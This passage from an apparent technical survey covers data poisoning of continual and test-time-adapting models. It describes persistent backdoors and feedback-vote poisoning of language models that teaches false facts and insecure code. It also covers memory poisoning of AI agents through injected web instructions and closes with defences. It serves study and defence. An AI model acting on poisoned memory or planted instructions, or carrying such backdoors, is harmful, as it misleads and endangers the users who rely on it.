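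An attacker who cares only about the final weight should therefore poison late in the first case and early in the second. An attacker who wants the weight to be wrong throughout should poison early in both. With a constant rate of 0.01, raising the first number by 1 adds about 0.98 to the sum of all 400 updated weights, while raising the last by 1 adds only 0.01.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, call these two goals semi-online and fully-online. The semi-online goal fits a model that a company trains on a stream and then freezes, while the fully-online goal fits one that makes decisions as it learns, such as a share-price predictor. They tested attacks on linear classifiers trained on streams of 400 items from four datasets, including a collection of spam, and let the attacker change a limited number of items.

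The positions they attacked mostly match the one-weight example. With a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, attacks on the final model changed items near the end of the stream. Attacks on every model mostly changed items near the beginning, though the changes were more spread out on some datasets. With a fast-shrinking rate, both kinds of attack concentrated on the beginning. Learners with that rate were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early items largely determine the model. Simply flipping labels did less damage than the best computed attack.

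But the attacker in these experiments knew the whole stream in advance, whereas a spammer doesn't know what mail other people will send next week.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption by treating poisoning as a control problem, like steering a car in gusty wind. At each step, the attacker sees the current weights $\theta_t$ and the next item $z_t$, and replaces the item with an altered version $a_t$. The cost of the step is

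$$\lambda \, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t).$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how much the attacker changed the item. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the first. The attacker tries to minimise the weighted sum of these terms over time, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. A large change now may be worthwhile if it makes many later models worse.

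Without knowing what data will arrive, the attacker can only estimate the best plan from the data so far. They draw a likely series of future items from past ones, plan the best changes to all of them, make only the first change, and plan again when the next real item arrives. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, in cars and chemical plants.

Zhang and his co-authors also bounded what the attacker loses by estimating. If the estimated distribution of the data differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$, and no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, the extra total cost is at most

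$$\frac{\gamma \, C_{\max} \, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound shrinks as the attacker sees more data, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it rules out the worst possible result only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01.

This attacker still sees every item before the learner does, can replace any of them, and sees the weights after every update. That level of access fits someone who has broken into the data pipeline better than an ordinary user. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also objects that existing attacks that target the model after every update either took too much computation for large inputs and long streams or required the entire clean stream.

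### Attacks on labels alone

In 2023, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied a simpler attack that changes only labels. In their model, a "teacher" supplies correct labels $y$, a "student" learns from them, and an attacker in between pulls each label towards a target $y^*$:

$$y' = (1 - a)\,y + a\,y^*.$$

The attacker chooses $a$, and a constant $C$ sets the penalty for changing labels relative to the benefit of moving the student. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best choice is $a = 1/(C+1)$. The student's weights then settle at the same fraction, $d = 1/(C+1)$, of the way from the correct weights to the attacker's.

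Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every answer, so the target weights are $-w$, where $w$ are the correct weights. The student ends up with $(1 - 2d)w$. If $C$ is 1.5, $d$ is 0.4 and the student's weights are $0.2w$. Its scores are much too small but have the right signs, so every answer is still correct. If $C$ is 0.8, $d$ is about 0.56, the weights are about $-0.11w$ and every answer is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero as $C$ falls below 1. An operator who tracked only accuracy would get no warning, but one who also tracked the size of the scores would see them shrink.

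Small batches help the attacker. With $P$ items in each batch and an attacker who looks only one update ahead,

$$d = \left(\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1\right)^{-1}.$$

The student's average weights reach the halfway point when $C$, the attacker's penalty for changing labels, is 1.2 for batches of ten and 3 for single items. The attack on single items therefore still works at three times the large-batch limit. Single items are easier to attack because the attacker can tailor the change to each one, whereas a change applied to a whole batch has to work on average.

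Margiotta et al. also found that when the attacker can change only a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, the critical value of $C$ in large batches falls from 1 to $\rho$. They assume the attacker can push the altered labels past the target to make up for the clean ones, which is impossible when a label can only be "spam" or "not spam". If swapping a label is the strongest change available, $d$ can't exceed $\rho$ in large batches, so the attacker needs control of more than half the labels, as did the spammer who pressed "not spam".

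Accuracy also collapsed suddenly in experiments with handwritten 1s and 7s and with photographs of cats and dogs, including on large networks in which only the last layer kept learning. In the simpler simulations, the attacker who looked one update ahead did almost as well as one who knew the whole future stream. Zhang and colleagues had reported that a similar short-sighted method did poorly, but Margiotta and colleagues first tuned how heavily the attacker weighed the next update. Knowing the future therefore seems to help a well-tuned label attack very little. However, this attacker saw the student's weights and the correct labels throughout, and the student had no defence.

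### Accumulative poisoning

An operator who watches accuracy can stop training when it starts to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that leaves almost no time to react. The early poisoned batches keep accuracy close to normal, but they change the weights so that the gradient of one particular later batch, the trigger, points opposite to the gradient for the model's other answers. As described earlier, training on such a batch harms those answers, so accuracy falls suddenly when the model trains on the trigger. The trigger batch can itself be clean.

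In one experiment, a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 updates, then on poisoned data for the next 1,000. A single update on a trigger batch then lowered its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without that preparation, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Those figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in their updates. The attacker wrote the updates directly, which is much more powerful than supplying images. In the simulation of ordinary online learning, where the attacker could only alter images, the largest drop in accuracy was about 11 percentage points, from 81.2% to 70.1%. The attacker changed each colour value by up to a tenth of its full range. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch with the same limit lowered accuracy by less than three points. When the attacker altered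 only a tenth of each batch, the drop was about six points.

The attacker also had to see the model's weights at every step and know the trigger batch in advance. Even in the federated simulation, capping the size of each update could keep accuracy near 70%, although a tight cap also slows learning from clean data.

### Attacks on weight penalties

Continual learners also have to avoid catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to penalise changes to important weights. As *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) explains, these methods give every weight an importance score after each task and then make changes to the important ones costly. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on the new task by minimising

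$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks and $F_i$ is its importance. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 1 by the same amount adds only 0.01.

The penalty discourages forgetting but doesn't prevent it. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) altered the images of a new task so that learning them would damage performance on old tasks as much as possible. The attacker needs old data to measure that damage, but these learners don't keep any. So the attacker reconstructs rough substitutes from the model's weights by searching for images that the model confidently assigns to each old category. The attacker then adjusts the new images, simulates one training step, checks how much the loss on the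 substitutes has risen, and repeats. The attack worked about as well with these substitutes as with real old data.

In one test, a model trained with EWC learned CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, as ten tasks of ten categories each. After the last task, its accuracy on the earlier tasks was on average 5.2 percentage points lower than when it first learned them.

| Change to the last task's images | Average loss on earlier tasks | Accuracy on the last task |
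|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise, up to 0.1 | 5.1 points | 67.0% |
| Attack, up to 0.1 | 12.6 points | 51.0% |
| Attack that tries to preserve the last task, up to 0.1 | 9.5 points | 58.8% |
| Attack, up to 0.3 | 29.1 points | 25.5% |
| Attack that tries to preserve the last task, up to 0.3 | 24.7 points | 42.2% |

The attack also worked on four other penalty methods. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the damage slightly but made the model worse at learning overall. However, the stronger attacks would be hard to hide, because a change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 steps in a colour value, and even the version designed to preserve accuracy on the last task lowered it by 26 points. The attacker also needs the model's weights and all the data for the new task.

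### Attacks on replay

The other common remedy is replay, in which the learner stores a small sample of old examples in a buffer and mixes some of them into each new batch. Poison in the buffer does more harm than the same poison in the stream, because the learner trains on it repeatedly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an attacker who can write to the buffer and mislabels every example in it. The attacker needs access to the company's storage or labeling process, but not to the model's weights.

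An attacker can do damage without changing any example. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) studied an insider who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. The company checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same and that their mix of categories stays close to the mix in the buffer of stored examples. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the buffer held 500 examples and each replay batch had 50, or about five per category once the learner had seen all ten categories. One form of the check allowed a tenth of the batch, or five examples, to move between categories, so the insider could stop replaying one category altogether and replay another twice as much.

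With plain replay, final accuracy fell from 50.4% to 25.1% under that check. Under another check, which penalises leaving a category out more heavily, it fell to 29.3%, and the attack was harder to detect. With a more robust form of replay, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 34.2%. These are large effects for such a small shift between categories. Part of the damage may come from the insider's ability to choose which examples to replay within each category, which the check did not cover. The attack requires control of the company's own software, so a user who can only send data couldn't carry it out.

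Some learners replay artificial examples from a generative model instead of storing real ones. An attacker can poison these learners' training images with a pattern that the generator fails to reproduce. The classifier learns different things from the original and replayed images, so the damage appears only when replay begins.

### Poisoning a single task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows much less. They supply the data for one task and never see the model or any other task. They can't compute gradients, so they use ordinary image corruptions such as blur, noise or low contrast, and leave the labels correct.

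The paper tests two main attacks. The first applies one corruption to every image in the task. The second, called bait, applies it to only half of the task's categories. If the task is to tell cats from deer and only the cats are blurred, the network can succeed by checking for blur, without learning what either animal looks like.

The main tests used learners that store no old examples. One of them, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs on the new images. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two categories each, after an attack on the third task. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on all ten categories together.

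| Training | Blurred images | Earlier categories | Poisoned task | Later categories | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All together | One category of the task | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Task by task | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Task by task | Whole task | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| Task by task | One category of the task | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

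The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the network learned all the tasks together. When it learned them one at a time, the bait attack also lowered its scores by 18.5 points on earlier categories and 13.7 on later ones, even though the data for those were clean. Pawlak and colleagues explain that the joint network trains on clean images of the other categories alongside the poisoned ones, whereas the continual learner trains on the poisoned task alone. After a bait attack, the continual learner assigned almost no clean test images to the blurred category and far too many to the unblurred one.

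Corrupting the whole task sometimes did more damage than bait. On CIFAR-100, it lowered overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%, while bait lowered it to 39.9%. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a bigger collection, where corrupting the whole task lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7% and bait lowered it to 35.1%. Using several corruptions at once did less damage than using one.

When the researchers increased LwF's penalty on forgetting tenfold, the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1.

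This attacker needs little knowledge but a lot of control over the training data, since corrupting 80% of the images in the chosen categories did much less damage than corrupting all of them. The attack would suit a dishonest supplier who provides all the photographs for a new product line, but not one user among thousands. A buffer of 2,000 clean examples also stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks. With it, the bait attack on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy on earlier and later categories by less than one point, although it still damaged the poisoned task. A real buffer might not be clean, however, since an attacker could have poisoned earlier tasks too.

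Checking accuracy on part of the new data doesn't reveal the attack, because that part contains the same corruption. Pawlak and colleagues instead measure how much training on a new task changes the network. They run the task's images through the network before and after training, average the activity in each layer, and measure how far each average moved. They add up these distances from the first layer to the last and record how steeply the total rises. A poisoned task tends to produce a steeper rise. To set the alarm threshold, the maker trains repeatedly on a trusted early task and takes the steepest rise from those runs. If a later task's rise exceeds the threshold, the maker restores the weights saved before that task and skips the task.

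The method caught 80% of whole-task attacks and 60% of bait attacks, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks in the bait test. If 8% of tasks were poisoned with bait, it would catch 48 of the 80 poisoned tasks in every 1,000 and discard about 20 clean ones. The attacks were not designed to avoid the detector, so an attacker who knew about it might evade it more often.

### Backdoors that survive later training

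A backdoor has to survive until the attacker uses it, and later training can erase it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three established backdoors during the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. In one example, the trigger should have made the model classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. One backdoor failed on this image by the second task, another by the third and the last by the fourth. The decline was less complete across many images. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a continual learning method, the three backdoors' success rates fell as training went on but averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks.

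The researchers then designed two backdoors to last longer. The attacker hides the "blind" version in code that computes the training loss, and might publish that code in a public repository for developers to use. The code adds triggers to some of the developer's own training images and changes their labels, which reinforces the backdoor during every task. The attacker never sees the data or the model, but the developer has to run the attacker's code throughout training.

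The "latent" version requires the attacker to control the training of only one task, for example by supplying a pretrained model that the developer trains further. It relies on some neurons changing much less than others during later tasks. In one experiment, the weights of 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. Different tasks also used mostly different neurons. The attacker therefore finds the neurons most important to the task they control and ties the trigger to those. When the researchers tied it to random neurons instead, the backdoor began to fail at the second task.

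They tested the latent version with six continual-learning methods, two network designs and three image datasets, using a small black square as the trigger. The average success rate over the five or ten tasks was between 82% and 95%, usually around 90%. In a test on text, the trigger was the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, added to posts about hockey. The classifier labelled these posts as baseball 93.4% of the time on average over ten tasks, and 85% of the time in the tenth. An orange ball in front of a camera also worked as a trigger, with success rates of 82% and 86%.

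Both versions attack the supply of code or pretrained models, so neither could come from an ordinary user's data. This is a realistic risk for developers who download code or models, but they would face it even if they froze the model after training.

### When clean training washes poison out

Clean data can gradually remove the effect of poison from an online learner even if no one notices the attack, whereas a frozen model stays poisoned until its maker replaces it. In the one-weight example with a constant learning rate of 0.01, the effect of a poisoned number halves after every 69 clean numbers and is below 2% of its original size after 400. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to keep sending poison, as the boiling-frog attacker did. If the learning rate shrinks over time, early poison fades much more slowly.

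Clean data repair only what they cover, as with users' reports to the spam filter. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the later tasks were clean, but accuracy on the earlier categories stayed low because the later tasks contained no examples of them. The gap between a poisoned and an unpoisoned model can also shrink without the poisoned model recovering. In the team's CIFAR-10 test with EWC, accuracy on earlier categories was 6.3% after the bait attack, compared with 22.2% for an unpoisoned model. Two clean tasks later, the poisoned model's accuracy had dropped to 3.7%, but the gap had narrowed from 15.9 to 7.9 points because the unpoisoned model had forgotten even more, falling to 11.6%.

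Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve the effects of poisoned data. A weight penalty discourages changes to important weights, so it also protects any backdoor that depends on them. Replay repairs damage if the buffer is clean, but poisoned examples in the buffer train the damage back into the model.

The experiments on lasting backdoors covered at most ten tasks, a short sequence for a deployed product. At its fastest pace, Cursor could update its coding model, Composer, ten times in about two days, although each update probably changes the model less than learning a new task does.

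## Can user feedback and test-time inputs be used to poison a model?

The attackers who did the most damage to continual learners supplied a whole task's data, wrote part of the training code or watched the model's weights as they changed. Ordinary users can't do any of this, but they can send inputs to a deployed model and, in many products, rate its answers. Some systems train on both.

### How a model adapts to its inputs

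A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly when the camera lens fogs up. Test-time adaptation adjusts it to the new conditions using only the unlabelled photographs it has to classify. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, report results for seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. An ordinary network misclassified 43.8% of the most heavily corrupted photographs, and the adaptation methods reduced this to between 16% and 21%.

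Most of these methods start with the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a number $h$ that the previous layer computed for an image and rescales it:

$$z = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over many images. A frozen network uses the values from its training images, which no longer fit when every picture is foggy. An adapting network computes them afresh from each incoming batch.

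This makes the answer for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose an attacker submits ten of the 200 images in a batch. For the 190 clean images, $h$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the attacker designs the other ten so that $h$ is 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. A clean image with $h = 0.5$ now gets $z = -0.11$ instead of about 0.5, so the sign changes even though nobody altered that image. A deep network has many such layers, and the attacker can shift thousands of these numbers at once.

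Many methods also change some of the weights. One of the best known, TENT, takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of its uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to category $k$. The entropy is 0.67 when the model is 60% sure of "cat" and 40% sure of "dog", and 0.33 when the split is 90% to 10%. The easiest way to lower it is to become surer of "cat", whether or not the picture shows a cat. If an attacker sends pictures that the model gets wrong, it can therefore train itself to be more confident in its mistakes. The normalisation values last for only one batch, but the changed weights also affect later users.

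### Changing the answer for someone else's image

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested this with a powerful attacker in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker tried to make the model give one particular benign image a chosen wrong label. The attacker knew the model's weights, could see every other image in the batch and could submit any valid images. The table gives the success rates for batches of 200, on moderately corrupted photographs.

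| Photographs | Malicious images in the batch | Success, normalisation only | Success, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% | 100% |

These attacks exploited only the normalisation values, and TENT's weight updates made the attacks slightly less effective. The same approach could also raise the error rate across all the honest images in a batch, which rose from 47.8% to 79.0% on ImageNet-C when the batch included 20 malicious images.

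Limiting the changes to the malicious images made the attack harder but did not stop it. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker needed 32 malicious images, or 16% of the batch, to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C. Mixing in the stored normalisation values helped more, because an attacker can't change those. With a hardened network and 60% of the weight on the stored values, 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time.

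The least realistic assumption is that the attacker sees everyone else's images before the model processes them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have this access, but a customer of an online service normally would not.

### Attackers who see only their own inputs

Su and colleagues tested a more ordinary attacker, who has the model's original weights, perhaps because the maker started from a public model, but can't see the updated weights or anyone else's images. They also placed the poisoned batches between batches from honest users, so an attack that only distorts the normalisation values achieves little, and the damage can reach those users only through the weights.

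Under these conditions, an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average error rate across the seven methods only from 18.3% to 20.1%. Su and colleagues designed two stronger attacks. The more effective one raised the average to 36.3%, but the result depended heavily on the adaptation method. The table shows the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C images under that attack.

| Adaptation method | No attack | 10% of inputs poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
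|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, which learns from every input | about 20% | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain inputs | about 18% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR, which also skips them and takes more cautious steps | about 19% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

Two other methods, CoTTA and ROID, stayed below 20% in this test even when half the inputs were poisoned. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk.

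Without adapting, the frozen network got 43.8% of these images wrong. A service using TENT would still make fewer errors than that with 10% of its inputs poisoned, but not with 20%. With SAR, it would make far fewer errors even at 50%. This holds only when the images are badly corrupted. A service that mostly receives clear photographs gains little from adapting, so it has less benefit to offset the damage from poisoning.

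The attacker in these tests could change each colour value by up to 0.3, so the better methods' low error rates are not due to a tight limit on those changes. Hiding the updated weights gave only modest protection, because the attacker kept a surrogate model and retrained it after each query to match the scores the service returned. Against EATA, one attack caused an error rate of 23.3% when the attacker used only the original weights, 45.2% with the retrained surrogate and 52.3% with the live weights. Returning labels without scores would make this copying harder.

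Su and colleagues investigated what made some methods safer by adding precautions one at a time to plain entropy minimisation, with half the inputs poisoned. Skipping uncertain inputs lowered the worst error rate from 73.9% to 46.2%. Also requiring consistent answers on altered copies of each image lowered it to 24.0%. Adding a running average of the weights, which moves a thousandth of the way towards the latest weights at each update, lowered it to 20.2%. Also randomly resetting some weights to their original values brought no further improvement.

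An attacker may not need the original weights. *R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack that exploits the model's own wrong predictions until the model collapses, and notes that an ordinary user could send the same kind of inputs by accident. The damage may be temporary, though. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) used surrogate models to attack four adaptation methods, and the target's performance always recovered eventually.

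### A backdoor without access to training

Attacks that make a model worse for everyone are fairly easy to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only images carrying a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The attacker fills part of a batch with altered images, which shift the normalisation values so that the model gives any image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. The model's predictions for other images stay close to normal. The attack works like a backdoor without tampering with the training data, but the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the victim's.

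When half of each batch came from the attacker, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 90% to 96% of the CIFAR-10-C images that carried the wave pattern, depending on the adaptation method. Without the attack, it gave those images that label about 3% of the time. The attack's success rate averaged about 60% when the attacker's share was spread evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually near 10%. On a busy service, an attacker would struggle to maintain even a 10% share unless they could predict which batch the victim's image would be in.

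Two of the precautions that Su and colleagues recommend did less well here. Skipping uncertain inputs had almost no effect, because the model's predictions were more certain for the attacker's images than for benign ones. CoTTA, which uses averaged weights, cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. But the rate rose back to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, even though the attack was not designed to counter averaging.

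### Language models that learn from prompts

Some experimental language models also train on the questions they receive. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct and rewarded. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) added about three harmful requests for every five competition maths questions. The training strengthened whatever the model already tended to do with such requests, which was usually to refuse. It also left five small models 1.5 to 14 percentage points less accurate at maths than training on the maths questions alone. An attacker who fails to make a model more harmful may therefore still make it less useful.

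This attack and the ones on image classifiers both depend on users sharing a model that adapts. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the problem, though they are usually less accurate. A chat service could similarly keep each user's updates separate. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that last for only one conversation. They can't affect other users, but learning from a user's own messages can still weaken the model's refusals within that conversation.

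### How a vote becomes a reward

Ratings are a more direct way to influence a shared model, because their purpose is to change its behaviour for everyone. A chatbot's maker can collect users' upvotes and downvotes and periodically train the next version on them. One method, KTO, needs only a prompt, the model's answer and a vote $f$, which is +1 or −1. Its loss for each vote is

$$1 - \sigma\left(f \beta \left[r - z_0\right]\right), \qquad r = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

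Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the votes count, and $z_0$ corrects for how far the model has moved overall. With $\beta = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the loss starts at 1/2. Doubling the probability of an upvoted answer lowers the loss to 1/3, while doubling the probability of a downvoted answer raises it to 2/3. Training reduces the loss, so it makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

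Accepted suggestions can serve the same purpose, as they do for Cursor's Tab model, so a programmer who keeps accepting insecure code is in effect giving the model positive feedback on it.

A user who votes on a model's answers has less control than someone who writes training examples, because the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe a way round this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer if it is false or downvotes it if it is true. The random choice matters because an upvote could not make the false statement any more likely if the model were already certain to give it in response to that prompt. When they tried such prompts on GPT-5, it gave the false statement 43% of the time.

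### What a few hundred votes can do

Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 votes, of which 200 were poisoned. In one, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented African animal called a "wag" as real. When asked to choose between a false statement describing the animal and a true one saying it did not exist, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. This rose to 65% when the attacker also put the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a maker who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

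Honest votes did little to dilute the attack. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning and 73% of the time after training with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. They suggest that votes on other subjects push the weights in unrelated directions and so don't correct the poisoning. Adding honest votes also adds training steps if the batch size stays the same, so the poisoned votes still have about the same total effect on the model. The model's maker could weaken that effect by training on only a random sample of the votes.

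But the model's choice between two statements is much easier to influence than its answers to open questions. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news without offering two statements, the model gave its original answers, even in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, poisoning 10% of the pairs had an effect of only about 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far below 65%.

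Insecure code was the exception. The attacker voted for programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website. After 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote for open requests had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write such code and the votes only had to make it do so more often, whereas the wag was a new concept. If so, votes are more dangerous for reinforcing bad behavior a model is already capable of than for teaching it new falsehoods.

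One person could cast 200 votes in a day. However, the researchers simulated the voting records and trained small models themselves, so the results do not show how the same votes would affect a commercial chatbot. Its maker may combine the votes with other training data, or filter and limit them, as the maker of a spam filter can with user reports.

### Poisoned memory

Many AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser) keep notes from one session to the next. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the agent writes to its memory after each session and retrieves from it before the next, so a malicious instruction in a web page or document can get into the notes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks of this kind that take effect only in a later session. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), one earlier attack got its entries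 into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets, though largely under idealised conditions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes more readily makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so whoever finds the false entry can delete it and any later notes the agent based on it, whereas deleting 200 poisoned votes after training would not undo their effect on the weights.

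## Do hardening and frequent retraining stop adversarial examples?

Hardening a classifier against adversarial examples stops many of the attacks it is designed for, but the classifier loses some accuracy. Frequent updating is a less dependable defence, because old attacks often work on new versions and an update can undo the hardening.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

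$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point, which can work about as well.

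Adversarial training does not guarantee protection, because PGD may miss the worst change. The protection depends heavily on the kind and size of change used in training. When Nasr and colleagues hardened Gmail's file classifier against changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes, attacks that exceeded the limit used in training almost always succeeded. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks handled new mask shapes but not new colours. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the best attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

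### How robust are hardened models?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones to measure how much hardening reduces accuracy. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Images and budget | Hardened models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Mean loss against an ordinary model of similar design |
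|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so the attack fooled it on about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. On ImageNet, the average hardened model was 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Much of that gap comes from differences in design, so the 8.5 points in the last column are a fairer estimate of how much hardening reduces accuracy. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% on unaltered images, still 13.1 points below the best ordinary model.

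The hardened models in the comparison date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a perfect score is probably impossible. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study predicting that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

Larger models and more training data also help, but slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with attacks that needed no access to the model. The attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by only about 13 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so part of the drop associated with each may be due to the other.

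### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues (2019) with establishing it. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

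$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

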